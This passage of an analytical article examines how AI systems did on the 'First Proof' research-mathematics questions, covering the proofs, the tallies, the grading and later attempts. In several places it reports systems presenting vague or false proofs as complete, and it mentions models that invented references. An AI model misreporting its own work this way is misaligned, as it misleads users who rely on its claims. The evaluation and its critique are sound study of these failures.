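3. For any numbers a and b, the score of Z times (a + b) is therefore the average of a · score(X) + b · score(Y) over those cases. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, and the cross term vanishes because scores average to zero. This gives (a + b)² I(Z) ≤ a² I(X) + b² I(Y).
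4. Setting a = 1/I(X) and b = 1/I(Y) turns this into 1/I(Z) ≥ 1/I(X) + 1/I(Y).

The second step needs a joint distribution, which specifies how often each pair of values of X and Y occurs together. Polynomials don't have one, because a root of p ⊞ q is not the sum of a particular root of p and a particular root of q. Finding a substitute is the main difficulty of Question 4.

GPT-5.2 Pro looked for a proof using random matrices. It started from a correct and standard description of p ⊞ q as the average of det(xI − A − UBUᵀ), where A and B are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are the roots of p and q, and U is a random rotation. After three pages of such facts, the answer listed properties of r = p ⊞ q at large values of x, far from the roots. It then asserted that Φ(r) can be obtained from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots, and that residue calculus would finish the proof.

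The residue of a function at a root γ is the coefficient of 1/(x − γ) in its expansion near γ. Here r′/r is the sum of 1/(x − γ) over all the roots, and its derivative is minus the sum of 1/(x − γ)². The derivative has only squared terms, so if the roots are distinct, its residues are all zero regardless of how the roots are spaced, and they contain no information about Φ.

### Why a better calculation would not have saved it

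In the paper by Abouzaid and colleagues, Srivastava gives two reasons why the strategy could not have worked even without the mistake about residues.

The first is that the answer never mentioned the score vectors of p and q. Φ(p) and Φ(q) are the squared lengths of these vectors, and Blachman's proof relates the score of the sum to the scores of its two parts. Studying r alone might produce a formula for Φ(r), but it would not relate that formula to Φ(p) and Φ(q).

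The second is that the answer never used the fact that ⊞ keeps roots real. The inequality is false for arbitrary polynomials, so any argument that would apply equally to all of them must contain an error. For example, let p = x³ − 2x + 1, which has three real roots, and q = x³ + x, whose roots are 0, i and −i. Then p ⊞ q = x³ − x + 1. By the formula for degree 3, the inequality fails because its left side is about −1.28 and its right side about −0.15. The short proof for degree 3 does not work here because s is negative for q.

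### A substitute for the joint distribution

Garza-Vargas and colleagues keep the last steps of Blachman's proof but replace the conditional average with a Jacobian, the matrix J that describes how the roots of p ⊞ q respond to small changes in the roots of p and q.

They let the roots of p move, each at the speed given by its entry in the score vector, so that the roots repel each other. A differential operator produces this motion, and the convolution commutes with such operators. If p moves for a time at and q for a time bt, then p ⊞ q moves for a time (a + b)t. Comparing the speeds at the start gives

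J(a · score(p), b · score(q)) = (a + b) · score(p ⊞ q),

which plays the role of Blachman's second step.

Under the motion, a gap d grows at speed 2/d, so the gaps of 3 and 4 in the example grow at 2/3 and 1/2. The third gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5, so it grows at (3 · 2/3 + 4 · 1/2)/5 = 4/5. Its own score vector would give 2/5. The formula predicts this factor of two for a = b = 1.

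The remaining step is to show that J does not lengthen vectors, meaning that ‖J(u, v)‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² whenever the entries of u and the entries of v each sum to zero. This is the hardest part of the proof, and it depends on the roots being real. It uses a convexity theorem by Heinz Bauschke and colleagues about hyperbolic polynomials, which are polynomials in several variables that have only real roots along every line in a certain direction. The proof then concludes with Blachman's algebra.

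This is not the only possible route, since OpenAI's team found a very different proof in the week after the release.

### Question 6: light sets in a graph

Spielman's question is whether every graph has a large ε-light set of vertices. The Laplacian L of a graph is a matrix with one row and one column for each vertex. Each diagonal entry is the number of edges at that vertex, and each off-diagonal entry is −1 if an edge joins the two vertices and 0 otherwise. If x assigns a number to each vertex, then xᵀLx is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the numbers at the edge's two ends.

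Let L be the Laplacian of a graph, and for a set S of its vertices, let L_S be the Laplacian of the graph that keeps only the edges with both ends in S. The set S is ε-light if εL − L_S is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀL_S x ≤ ε · xᵀLx for every vector x.

A natural first idea, putting each vertex in S with probability ε, is only guaranteed to meet the limit on average. Each edge then has both ends in S with probability ε², so the edges inside S contribute on average a fraction ε² of the total, which is less than the limit. But S has to work for every list of numbers at once, and some lists may concentrate the total on a few edges inside S.

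Spielman avoids this by choosing the vertices one at a time. He rescales the matrices so that S is ε-light exactly when no eigenvalue of the rescaled L_S exceeds ε. He keeps all the eigenvalues below a limit u, which he raises a little at each step. To stop them from clustering just below u, he tracks a "barrier", the sum of 1/(u − λ) over the largest eigenvalues λ, which becomes very large if any eigenvalue gets close to u.

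Suppose the graph has n = 4,200 vertices and ε = 0.1, so the target size is εn/42 = 10. The proof starts with one vertex in S and u = 0.05. No edge lies inside S yet, so the ten eigenvalues in the barrier are all zero and the barrier is 10/0.05 = 200. Each new vertex raises u by 21/n = 0.005, and Spielman chooses the vertex so that the barrier stays at or below 200. After ten more vertices, u has reached 0.1 and S is still ε-light.

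He also has to show that a suitable vertex always exists. At least half of the remaining vertices keep the barrier low enough, and more than half satisfy a second condition, which limits how strongly S is connected to the rest of the graph, so at least one vertex satisfies both. He measures the connections with leverage scores. In an unweighted graph, an edge's leverage score is its effective resistance when each edge is treated as an electrical resistor.

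### What the two systems answered

Gemini made some correct statements and then explained only very vaguely how to finish, but still claimed to have proved that the constant exists. Spielman doubts that the approach can work. He doesn't identify a false step, and the ending may be too vague to contain one. His doubt is an expert's judgment, whereas Srivastava and Weinberger give reasons why the approaches to their questions must fail.

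GPT-5.2 Pro said it could not answer the question. It offered a partial result instead, that the constant c cannot be larger than 1/2 if it exists. Spielman confirms the bound but doesn't describe the system's argument for it. A graph made of n/2 separate edges, no two of which share a vertex, is enough to prove it:

1. Suppose S contains both ends of some edge. Put the number 1 on one end and 0 on every other vertex. The sum of squared differences is 1, and all of it comes from an edge inside S, so S is not ε-light for any ε below 1.
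2. An ε-light set can therefore contain only one end of each edge, which means at most n/2 vertices.
3. If every graph has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices, then cε ≤ 1/2 for every ε below 1. This is possible only if c ≤ 1/2.

Small values of ε lead to the same bound. Suppose a graph consists of separate groups of m vertices, with every pair within a group connected. If ε is below 2/m, an ε-light set can contain only one vertex from each group, so it has at most n/m vertices. Letting ε approach 2/m again gives c ≤ 1/2.

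Spielman's proof shows that the best constant is at least 1/42, and the system's bound shows that it is at most 1/2. The question was whether any positive constant works. The system's bound makes no progress on this, because an upper bound of 1/2 would also hold if the answer were no.

### Question 7: lattices with a half-turn

Question 7 concerns uniform lattices in semisimple groups, such as the group of symmetries of the hyperbolic plane. A lattice is a discrete group of symmetries that repeats a pattern throughout a space, like the symmetries of an endless tiling. It is uniform if copies of one bounded piece cover the whole space. It has 2-torsion if it contains a symmetry other than the identity, such as a half-turn, that gives the identity when applied twice.

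The fundamental group of a manifold describes the loops in it. Unrolling all the loops produces the universal cover, on which the fundamental group acts without fixing any point. For a circle, the universal cover is the line and the group consists of the whole-number translations. A space is rationally acyclic if it has the same rational homology as a point. This is weaker than being contractible, because rational homology doesn't detect loops that become trivial when repeated several times.

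A uniform lattice without torsion is always the fundamental group of a closed manifold with a contractible universal cover. Dividing the lattice's natural space by its action gives this manifold, and the quotient is smooth because no symmetry in the lattice except the identity fixes a point. If the lattice contains a half-turn, the points it fixes become singular in the quotient. Weinberger asked whether such a lattice could be the fundamental group of some other closed manifold, if the universal cover only has to be rationally acyclic.

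In *Finiteness properties for some rational Poincaré duality groups*, Fowler (2012) constructs closed manifolds with rationally acyclic universal covers whose fundamental groups contain elements of any chosen finite order. But lattices with torsion cannot be the fundamental groups of such manifolds. Fowler proved this for torsion of odd order in his PhD thesis, and Weinberger proved the case of order 2 with Sylvain Cappell and M. Yan.

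### A lemma that fails on the real line

The answers to both prompts relied on the same false lemma about fixed points. The Lefschetz number of a map is an alternating sum of the traces of the map's action on the homology of a space. On a suitable compact space, any map with a nonzero Lefschetz number has a fixed point. The lemma extended a statement of this type to spaces that are not compact.

Weinberger's counterexample is a translation of the real line, such as x → x + 1. This map has no fixed points, so the theorem would require its Lefschetz number to be zero. The Lefschetz number as the systems defined it is −1, the value given by homology theories that account for how the line extends to infinity. Ordinary homology gives +1, which also contradicts the theorem.

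Such a lemma would settle Question 7 in a few lines. If the universal cover is rationally acyclic, every symmetry in the fundamental group has a nonzero Lefschetz number. By the lemma, a half-turn would then have a fixed point, which is impossible because the fundamental group acts without fixed points. But the same argument would wrongly rule out the circle, whose fundamental group acts on the line by translations.

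Some other AI proofs used the rule that a double cover has twice the Euler characteristic of the space it covers. For a finite complex, which is a space built from finitely many points, edges, faces and so on, the Euler characteristic is the number of even-dimensional pieces minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. The rule holds for finite complexes because each piece lifts to two copies, but it can fail for infinite ones. For example, the infinite-dimensional sphere is a double cover of the space made by identifying its opposite points. The sphere is contractible and the space it covers is rationally acyclic, so both have Euler characteristic 1 when computed from rational homology. Weinberger builds a three-dimensional counterexample, so the rule can fail even in finite dimensions.

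### Why no proof of this kind can work

Fowler's paper uses Lefschetz numbers correctly here. The argument first divides the universal cover by a torsion-free subgroup of finite index, which gives a compact space. The remaining finite group acts on this space without fixed points, so the Lefschetz numbers of its non-identity elements are all zero. The group also acts on the lattice's own natural quotient, where elements may have fixed points. The two spaces have the same rational homology, so the Lefschetz numbers agree, and the fixed-point set of each non-identity element must have Euler characteristic zero.

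This rules out some groups. In one of Fowler's examples, a group of order n acts on a torus and fixes n separate points. The set of fixed points has Euler characteristic n, so the corresponding group can't act freely with a compact quotient on any rationally acyclic complex. But if the fixed points form a circle, the Euler characteristic is zero and the argument gives no contradiction.

Fowler's main theorem, by contrast, is an existence result. If, for every nontrivial subgroup of the finite group, each connected component of the fixed set has Euler characteristic zero, then there is a finite complex with the required fundamental group and a rationally acyclic universal cover.

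Weinberger uses this to show that the AI strategy could not succeed. If Γ is any uniform lattice with 2-torsion and M³ is a closed hyperbolic 3-manifold, then the product of Γ with the fundamental group of M³ is also a uniform lattice with 2-torsion. Each fixed set for this product has M³ as a factor. Since M³ has Euler characteristic zero and Euler characteristics multiply in products, every fixed set has Euler characteristic zero and Fowler's theorem applies. The resulting complex also satisfies rational Poincaré duality, a symmetry between low- and high-dimensional homology that closed orientable manifolds have.

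The AI proofs used only two properties of the supposed manifold, that it is a finite complex and that it satisfies Poincaré duality. Weinberger's example has both, along with a lattice of the right kind and a rationally acyclic universal cover, so no proof that relies only on those properties can be valid. Correcting the lemma would not have been enough, because a valid proof has to use a property that manifolds have and this complex lacks.

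### Where the human proof uses the manifold

Cappell, Weinberger and Yan first reduce the problem to a lattice Γ made up of a torsion-free lattice π and one extra symmetry of order 2. The proof then compares two manifolds:

1. Let M be the closed manifold that π produces in the usual way. The extra symmetry acts on M and fixes some points.
2. Suppose a manifold X of the kind in the question exists for Γ. Its double cover Y has fundamental group π. The extra symmetry acts on Y too, but without fixed points.
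3. M and Y represent the same class in the homology of π. To show this, the authors use the Novikov conjecture, a statement about which features of a manifold its fundamental group determines, and which mathematicians have proved for groups like π.
4. The image of this class in the homology of Γ, with coefficients modulo 2, depends only on the points that the symmetry fixes. For Y there are none, so the image is zero. For M it is not zero, which is a contradiction.

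The third step requires Y to be a manifold, not merely a complex with Poincaré duality, and the AI proofs have no corresponding step. The argument also uses the fixed points differently from the AI proofs. It relies on the homology class that the fixed set determines, which can be nonzero even when the fixed set's Euler characteristic is zero.

### An admitted failure and a confident false proof

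Howlett claims that AIs produced confident proofs for every problem. This may be true of the systems taken together, because Gemini claimed a proof even for Question 6. It is not true of GPT-5.2 Pro, which offered no proof for that question. The systems also acknowledged the limits of some of their answers to Question 2.

An admitted failure and a false proof both count as unsolved in a tally of correct answers, but they are very different for someone who needs the result. A reader can see at once from GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to Question 6 that the system did not settle the question, and the bound of 1/2 is true. In the answers to Question 7, the reader has to find the false lemma among the correct ones. The counterexample takes one line, but the reader has to think of testing the lemma on a noncompact space. The conclusion that no such manifold exists is also true, so checking it against the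 known answer would only make the proof look more trustworthy.

The admission is more striking because both prompts stated that the question had an answer. But a user could not rely on getting the same reply. *An Attempt at "First Proof"* (2026) is one user's account of trying a question on ChatGPT and Gemini. The proof ideas it describes, including edge resistances and random sampling of vertices, closely match Question 6. Both systems correctly answered yes, but they presented incomplete proofs as complete. The user thought ChatGPT's ideas were more promising, though it could not finish the proof either.

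The organizers did not publish how often the systems admitted failure. GPT-5.2 Pro did so on Question 6, but one case can't show that it could identify the problems it couldn't solve. Its answer to Question 4 suggests that it often couldn't, or at least didn't tell the user. In that answer it asserted that a routine calculation would complete the proof, although it had no way of relating Φ(p ⊞ q) to Φ(p) and Φ(q). A user who trusted this claim because the system had admitted failure on Question 6 would have been misled.

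## Did the results justify the conclusion that AI systems struggled?

The results justified the conclusion that AI systems struggled with these ten questions. The systems answered two correctly, or four on a more generous count, even though most features of the tests raised the score. But the results can't show how often AI systems would have succeeded at research mathematics in general, because there were only ten questions and the organizers chose them by hand.

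### The conclusion and its wording

Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that, given one attempt at each question, "the best publicly available AI systems struggle to answer many of our questions". This claim is cautious because it leaves out unreleased systems, covers "many" questions rather than most, and applies only to the organizers' own questions. The organizers added that they expected to "coax" better answers out of the systems by interacting with them.

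"Struggle" is the vaguest word in the conclusion. The organizers didn't decide in advance how many correct answers would still count as struggling, so readers have to judge whether the word fits. It fits two correct answers out of ten well, but it would have been hard to defend at six or seven.

In the same paper, the organizers wrote that most of the questions are lemmas from larger works whose main theorems are out of reach for current AI. This is a bolder claim, and they don't report testing any system on those theorems. The claim was plausible, since a system that can't prove a lemma will often fail at the theorem that depends on it. But a theorem can have several proofs, and some may not need the lemma.

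### The tally

| Question | Best outcome in the tests | Strict count | Lenient count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Hairer) | Cited a rough sketch as a full proof | No | No |
| 2 (Nelson) | Good reduction, then a false key step | No | No |
| 3 (Williams) | Gave a trivial solution that the question excluded | No | No |
| 4 (Srivastava) | Followed a strategy that cannot work | No | No |
| 5 (Blumberg) | Right theorem, loose proof | No | Yes |
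| 6 (Spielman) | Vague proof from Gemini, admitted failure from GPT-5.2 Pro | No | No |
| 7 (Weinberger) | Relied on a false lemma | No | No |
| 8 (Abouzaid) | Right near the corners, repairable error in joining the pieces | No | Yes |
| 9 (Kileel) | Essentially correct | Yes | Yes |
| 10 (Kolda) | Correct, and faster than the author's method | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The lenient count adds the two repairable proofs, for Questions 5 and 8, but that leaves six of the ten questions unanswered, which is still "many".

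Both totals combine the results of two systems. Kolda writes that both systems solved her question, and at least one of them solved Question 9, so one system had a strict score of two and the other had one or two. Combining results makes more difference when there are more systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the second batch, seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one of four systems. *ProofCouncil*, the harness from one of the academic teams, solved six.

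The systems were much better at reaching the right conclusion than at proving it. As far as the authors' comments show, the best answer to each of the eight yes-or-no questions reached the correct conclusion, and the best answers to Question 5 stated the right theorem. A test that marked only final answers could have given the systems close to full marks. Luck could account for some of this, since the correct answer to six of the eight is "yes" and the systems had several tries at each. Some other runs got Questions 1 and 9 wrong. Still, the organizers' conclusion depends heavily on their decision to require proofs.

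### What raised the score

The organizers' tests can fairly be compared with one in which a single system gets one try at each of a random selection of research questions. They were easier than that test in several ways.

The organizers reported only the best answer to each question. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level proof tasks in theoretical computer science, gives an idea of how much this can raise a score. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, solved 23 tasks (5.8 percent) in a single run, but 55 (13.8 percent) in at least one of ten runs. If the model had a 5.8 percent chance of solving each task in each run, it would have solved about 45 percent of them in ten runs. The real gain was much smaller because the tasks differ in difficulty, and extra tries help mainly with those the model can solve only some of the time.

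More attempts would probably have helped on Question 9, since some runs solved it and others answered that the equations do not exist. They would have helped little on Question 7, where the approach was wrong. A single run on all ten questions would probably have produced one or two correct answers.

Someone also has to recognize the best of several attempts. Feng and colleagues write that using human expertise to do this offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's own ability. The organizers were well suited to the task because each author already knew a proof.

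Kolda's rewriting of Question 10 probably helped too. She improved the question after watching an AI fail, and it accounts for half of the strict score. This is reasonable in a test of proving, where a badly worded question would measure something else. But a mathematician who types in a lemma for the first time hasn't had the chance to revise it after seeing an AI fail.

The five-page cap on proofs probably raised the score as well, since a system has more chances to go wrong in a long argument. Excluding questions that need pictures probably raised it too. But a short proof can still be hard to find. Feng and colleagues point out that Weinberger had listed Question 7 as an open problem in a 2023 book, before he and his co-authors solved it. Most of the ten questions were lemmas, but this one was harder than a typical lemma.

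Questions 1, 9 and 10 had precedents online. Without them, the strict score falls to zero out of seven and the lenient score to two. Contamination could therefore have raised the systems' scores, but it can't explain why they did badly. Blumberg told Columbia News that the systems solved the problems that were close to something already in the literature.

The evidence for his explanation is thin. Questions 1 and 5 also had close precedents, and the systems did not fully solve either. If the two successes had fallen on the ten questions at random, the chance that both would be among the four with close precedents is 6 in 45, or about 13 percent. It is also unclear whether a fair test should exclude such questions. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Howlett, and mathematicians adapt known arguments all the time.

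### What could have lowered it

Using AI systems to screen the candidate questions could have lowered or raised the score. The screening removed questions for which a system found an existing answer, including some that would have been easy for that system. It also removed questions that the systems couldn't restate, some of which they would have had no chance of answering.

The larger uncertainty is about the roughly ten candidate questions that the organizers left out, because they didn't publish how the systems did on those. The success rate over all 20 or so candidates could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if the systems solved none of the omitted questions, to about 60 percent, if they solved all of them. The organizers wanted to explore the boundary of what the systems could do, so they may have deliberately chosen a mixture of questions the systems could and couldn't answer. They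 didn't remove every question that a system could answer, since two remained.

The organizers screened the second batch more strictly because they wanted to be confident that a standard approach would not solve any of the problems. They reported why they discarded two problems, and the models they used for screening solved none of the ten they kept. A low score for similar models on those ten would have been partly a result of the selection.

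The effect of letting authors grade answers to their own questions is also hard to predict. An author might hold an AI to a high standard because he has a particular proof in mind, or miss an error because he expects the conclusion. Kolda, at least, was generous, since she rated the AI answer above her own.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, had panels of at least three mathematicians grade other AI answers to the same ten questions without knowing which system had written them. Panel members disagreed about four of the ten answers from a system the paper calls GPT-5.2R, but unanimously rejected all 20 answers from two "deep research" tools. Zhao and colleagues were comparing these systems with their own, after the human solutions were public. Their results still suggest that experts mostly agree about bad proofs but disagree about nearly correct ones.

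In the preliminary tests, the answers to Questions 5 and 8 were near misses, and other graders might have passed one or both. A very strict grader might have objected to the "fidgety" part of the proof for Question 9. It is hard to see how any competent grader could have passed the answers to Questions 3, 4 or 7. Different graders might therefore have reported between one and four correct answers, and the organizers' conclusion would still have been justified at either end of that range.

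The ban on follow-up prompts certainly lowered the score below what a patient user could have achieved. But this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the organizers claimed only that AI systems struggled when given one attempt.

### What ten questions can show

If the ten questions were a random sample from a large pool, and the systems had a fixed success rate on that pool, two correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a very wide range of rates. The exact 95 percent interval excludes rates so high that the chance of two or fewer correct answers is below 2.5 percent, and rates so low that the chance of two or more is below 2.5 percent.

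For two correct answers out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent. At a success rate of 55.6 percent, the chance of two or fewer correct answers is 2.5 percent, which sets the upper limit. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the chance of two or more is also about 2.5 percent, which sets the lower limit. For the lenient count of four out of ten, the interval runs from about 12 to 74 percent.

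Ten questions are too few to distinguish a system that could prove half of all such lemmas, which would be a very useful research assistant, from one that could prove 3 percent, which would mostly waste its user's time. The organizers would have needed about 60 questions to estimate a success rate of around 20 percent to within ten percentage points.

Even the wide interval accounts only for chance, not for bias, and the ten questions were not a random sample. They came from ten members of one team, who avoided certain kinds of question and had seen how AI systems did on the candidate questions. The two successes also came from the best of several runs on two systems, so it isn't clear which success rate the interval would describe.

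None of this undermines the organizers' conclusion as they worded it. They limited it to "our questions", which they had tested, so they could count the failures without any statistical inference. The small sample does make it hard to predict from the result how an AI would do on a different lemma.

There is some evidence that the choice of systems made little difference. The preliminary tests did not include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but when it worked without extra software in Zhao and colleagues' study, the panels did not unanimously accept any of its answers.

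### How people read the results in February

Howlett, reporting for Scientific American on 14 February, began by saying that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". That goes well beyond what the organizers concluded. Testing two systems on ten lemmas gives little evidence of what the next systems will do, and proving lemmas is only part of a mathematician's job.

Mathematicians reacted differently to the same score. Litt said he had expected "maybe two to three unambiguously correct solutions" from public models, which was close to the actual result, though he said this after the results were known. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had recently used AI to solve one of the Erdős problems, was "somewhat disappointed" and thought the models had struggled. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University said colleagues had told him they were "in shock".

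These reactions are compatible because people judged the score against different expectations. Howlett notes that a few months earlier, an AI probably couldn't have produced even a few valid proofs at this level, so a mathematician who had last tried the systems in 2025 had reason to be shocked by two valid proofs. Barreto had already seen an AI help settle an open problem, which may be why he hoped for more.

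Abouzaid said that the correct AI solutions he had seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while mathematicians are trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century. That description doesn't fit Question 9 very well, so he may also have had outside submissions in mind. The human proof of Question 9 calculates with determinants, a typical 19th-century method, whereas the AI proof uses a group acting on a space of subspaces.

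Hairer had made a more basic complaint a week earlier, in an interview that The New York Times (2026) published on 7 February and The Star reprinted. He said the systems explained the easy parts at length and hurried through the crucial part. He compared some answers to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows where the proof starts and where it should end, wanders in between, and at some point writes "and therefore" and prays. The answers to Questions 4 and 6 closely match this description.

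Reactions became more positive once people had looked at the companies' own attempts with stronger systems. Williams said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the organizers were "quite impressed", and Litt said the systems performed better than he had expected.

### Was one prompt a fair test?

Armstrong also criticized one-shot testing. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe their attempt at the questions during the week before the solutions came out. "One prompt isn't enough," they write, and they call it "short-sighted" to conclude from one failed prompt that AI can't do research mathematics.

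Their follow-up prompts were mostly of two kinds. When the model was stuck, they told it to brainstorm further and plan how several AI agents could explore different paths. When it announced a proof, they told it to check the proof ruthlessly for gaps and bugs. They needed the second kind more often than they had expected, because the models kept claiming success too early. They also had one model check another's work, and found that models could spot errors in proofs of problems they couldn't solve themselves. They reported that this process had solved Questions 3 and 10, though they were still checking both proofs.

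This is a good objection to some of the headlines, but the organizers had not drawn the conclusion that Armstrong and colleagues criticize. They had said that interaction would produce better answers, and they left it out in the "interest of following a clear protocol". The public's attempts show why a clear protocol mattered. Some groups submitted proofs that seemed to come from a week of dialogue with an AI, and Williams asked how anyone could then judge "how much is human and how much is AI". The FAS Current's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* also reports that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done on its own.

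Even a follow-up with no mathematics in it can give an AI a hint. Feng and colleagues discuss a reviewer who asks an AI to clarify a technical point, and the AI then makes the argument rigorous. They think the result could still count as the AI's own work if the full transcript is public, but add that on problems this hard, only an expert would know which point to ask about. A request to "explain why the neighbourhoods are disjoint" would have directed the AI to the error in one of its answers to Question 8.

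The general prompts that Armstrong and colleagues describe avoid most of this difficulty, because they would be the same for any question. The organizers could have sent "now check your proof for gaps" after every answer. That protocol would have been just as clear as a single prompt and closer to how mathematicians use these systems, since they usually reply when they get a flawed proof. One of the project's main goals was to understand the role of AI in a mathematician's working life, but the one-shot rule suited the narrower question of what the systems could do without an expert.

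It is unclear how much such a loop would have added in February. Several groups built software that had publicly available models check each other's work, but according to Scientific American, these efforts together solved only one question beyond the two solved in the organizers' tests.

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues kept the rule against human interaction but let teams submit harnesses, which could draft, check and revise for up to 24 hours. On the nine problems that *ProofCouncil*'s developers analysed, their harness solved six and single queries to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four. The harness cost about $350 per problem attempted, or roughly $525 per problem solved. The single queries cost about $12 per problem attempted, or roughly $27 per problem solved.

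## Does the conclusion still hold?

The organizers' conclusion still holds for the systems they tested, but not for the best public AI systems. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new First Proof questions with one prompt each. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved most of the original ten questions by the time the human solutions came out.

### The companies' attempts in February

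OpenAI tried all ten questions on an internal model that it was still training. It posted the results at midnight Pacific time on 14 February, a minute after the deadline. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that six of the answers were probably correct. OpenAI later withdrew its answer to Question 2 but still considered at least five answers likely to be correct (Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10).

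James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, says the model could at first solve only Questions 9 and 10. The systems in the organizers' tests had solved the same two, so they were probably the easiest of the ten. The model later solved Question 6 and, two days after that, Question 4. Lee attributes this progress to the training, but the team was also learning which strategies looked promising, so repeated attempts may explain some of it.

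Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a research agent in which one component writes proofs and another checks them. Feng and colleagues ran two versions of it on different base models, and both produced answers to the same six questions. On the other four, the versions reported finding no solution, ran out of time or, in one case, produced a proof that a final automated check rejected. The team emailed the answers to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline to show that they had not used the human solutions.

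| Question | Organizers' tests | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia, better of two answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not solved | Not on OpenAI's list | No answer |
| 2 | Not solved | Wrong, by OpenAI's own account | Correct (4 of 4 experts) |
| 3 | Not solved | Not on OpenAI's list | No answer |
| 4 | Not solved | Likely correct | No answer |
| 5 | Borderline | Likely correct | Correct (4 of 4) |
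| 6 | Not solved | Likely correct | No answer |
| 7 | Not solved | Not on OpenAI's list | Correct (3 of 3) |
| 8 | Repairable error | Not on OpenAI's list | Correct (5 of 7) |
| 9 | Solved | Likely correct | Correct (4 of 4) |
| 10 | Solved | Likely correct | Correct (2 of 2) |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The two companies' systems solved eight questions between them, all except Questions 1 and 3. Scientific American also reports as many as eight, though some only "partially", while The FAS Current reports "at least six". The evidence is better for Aletheia's answers than for OpenAI's. Feng and colleagues published how many experts accepted each answer, although some of the experts were partly affiliated with Google. OpenAI published only its own summary of the feedback it received.

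Later reviewers mostly agreed with the verdicts on Aletheia. In Zhao and colleagues' blind review, the panels unanimously accepted five of its six answers and disagreed about the other. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also treats one of Aletheia's two answers to Question 7 as valid and the other as invalid, as Feng and colleagues had. The answers that Zhao and colleagues attribute to "GPT-5.2R" came from published First Proof submissions, so they are probably OpenAI's. If so, experts disagreed about four of the company's ten attempts.

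### How much did people help?

The organizers wrote on their website that an AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help isolating the core of a problem. OpenAI's attempts probably did not meet this standard. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful. After experts had read some of the proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also had the model exchange drafts with ChatGPT, and for some questions they chose the best of a few attempts.

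The suggestions and the requests for clarification matter most, because it takes an expert to judge which strategy is worth retrying or which step is weak. In the preliminary tests, asking for clarification might have fixed some of the vague steps in the best answers to Question 5.

OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. It later published examples meant to simulate its staff's interactions with the model. These are not a full transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much the staff contributed to each proof.

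Feng and colleagues pasted the questions into Aletheia unchanged and never replied to it. They helped only at the end, by choosing between the answers from its two versions, and they admit that this choice drew on their own expertise. Without that choice, one version solved four questions (2, 5, 9 and 10) and the other solved five (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10).

The version that solved four questions is the most useful comparison with the preliminary tests, because it used the same base model as Gemini 3 Deep Think. It solved Questions 2 and 5 as well as the two the organizers' systems had solved. Aletheia's repeated checking probably accounts for much of this gain, though Google may have updated the base model after the organizers' final runs. Despite the checking, this version misused the rule that a double cover has twice the Euler characteristic on Question 7, a mistake Weinberger had also found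 in the preliminary tests.

### Later attempts at the same ten questions

Zhao and colleagues have the best later result on the original questions. Their panels unanimously accepted eight of the ten answers from the team's own harness, RMA, and the blind grading was more rigorous than any in February. But when the paper came out in May, the human solutions had been online for about three months, as had the authors' explanations of why some AI strategies fail and the proofs from OpenAI and Aletheia, which already covered eight questions.

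A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can find such proofs on its own. It would be stronger evidence if the system had no web access and its training data ended before mid-February 2026. Even then, the developers might have used the published solutions to decide what their software should do, so new questions are a better test.

### How the organizers changed the test

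For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves. They allowed only public models and harnesses built on them, which excluded Aletheia, and turned down offers to test the companies' internal models. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge student who had found the February results disappointing, would have preferred to include internal models. His objection is reasonable, because a test of public models can't show how good the best systems are. But the organizers could verify that nobody helped the systems they ran, which they could not do in February.

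The organizers also replaced the authors' informal comments with grades from about 30 expert referees, who saw each answer under a random animal name.

The preliminary tests changed too. In late April, contributors tried their candidate problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 under "zero data retention", meaning that the companies keep no copy of the chats. Gilbert, a contributor, reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the models could not search the web in this mode and invented references. Participants also discussed whether proofs were more likely to be correct without web access, but they had no controlled comparison.

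The models in the April screening solved none of the ten problems that the organizers kept. About a month later, GPT-5.5 Pro solved five of them with one prompt each. The screening had left out that model and limited each attempt to 30 minutes. A low score in a preliminary test can therefore become outdated as soon as a slightly stronger model or a longer time limit is available.

The organizers also raised the limit on the length of the human proofs to eight pages in June and 12 in October.

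### June 2026: six or seven, four or five

Four systems produced 39 answers in June, of which 17 passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions. According to the verdicts Abouzaid and colleagues published, ProofCouncil solved six problems, UCLA's harness and GPT-5.5 Pro solved five each, and Princeton's harness solved one.

Castelvecchi also credits ProofCouncil with six solved problems, but Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and "four to five" for GPT-5.5 Pro. Problem 6 explains these ranges better than the borderline grades the article cites. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from submitting an answer to that problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved it when queried directly, and the organizers found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Giving ProofCouncil credit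 for the problem raises its score to seven.

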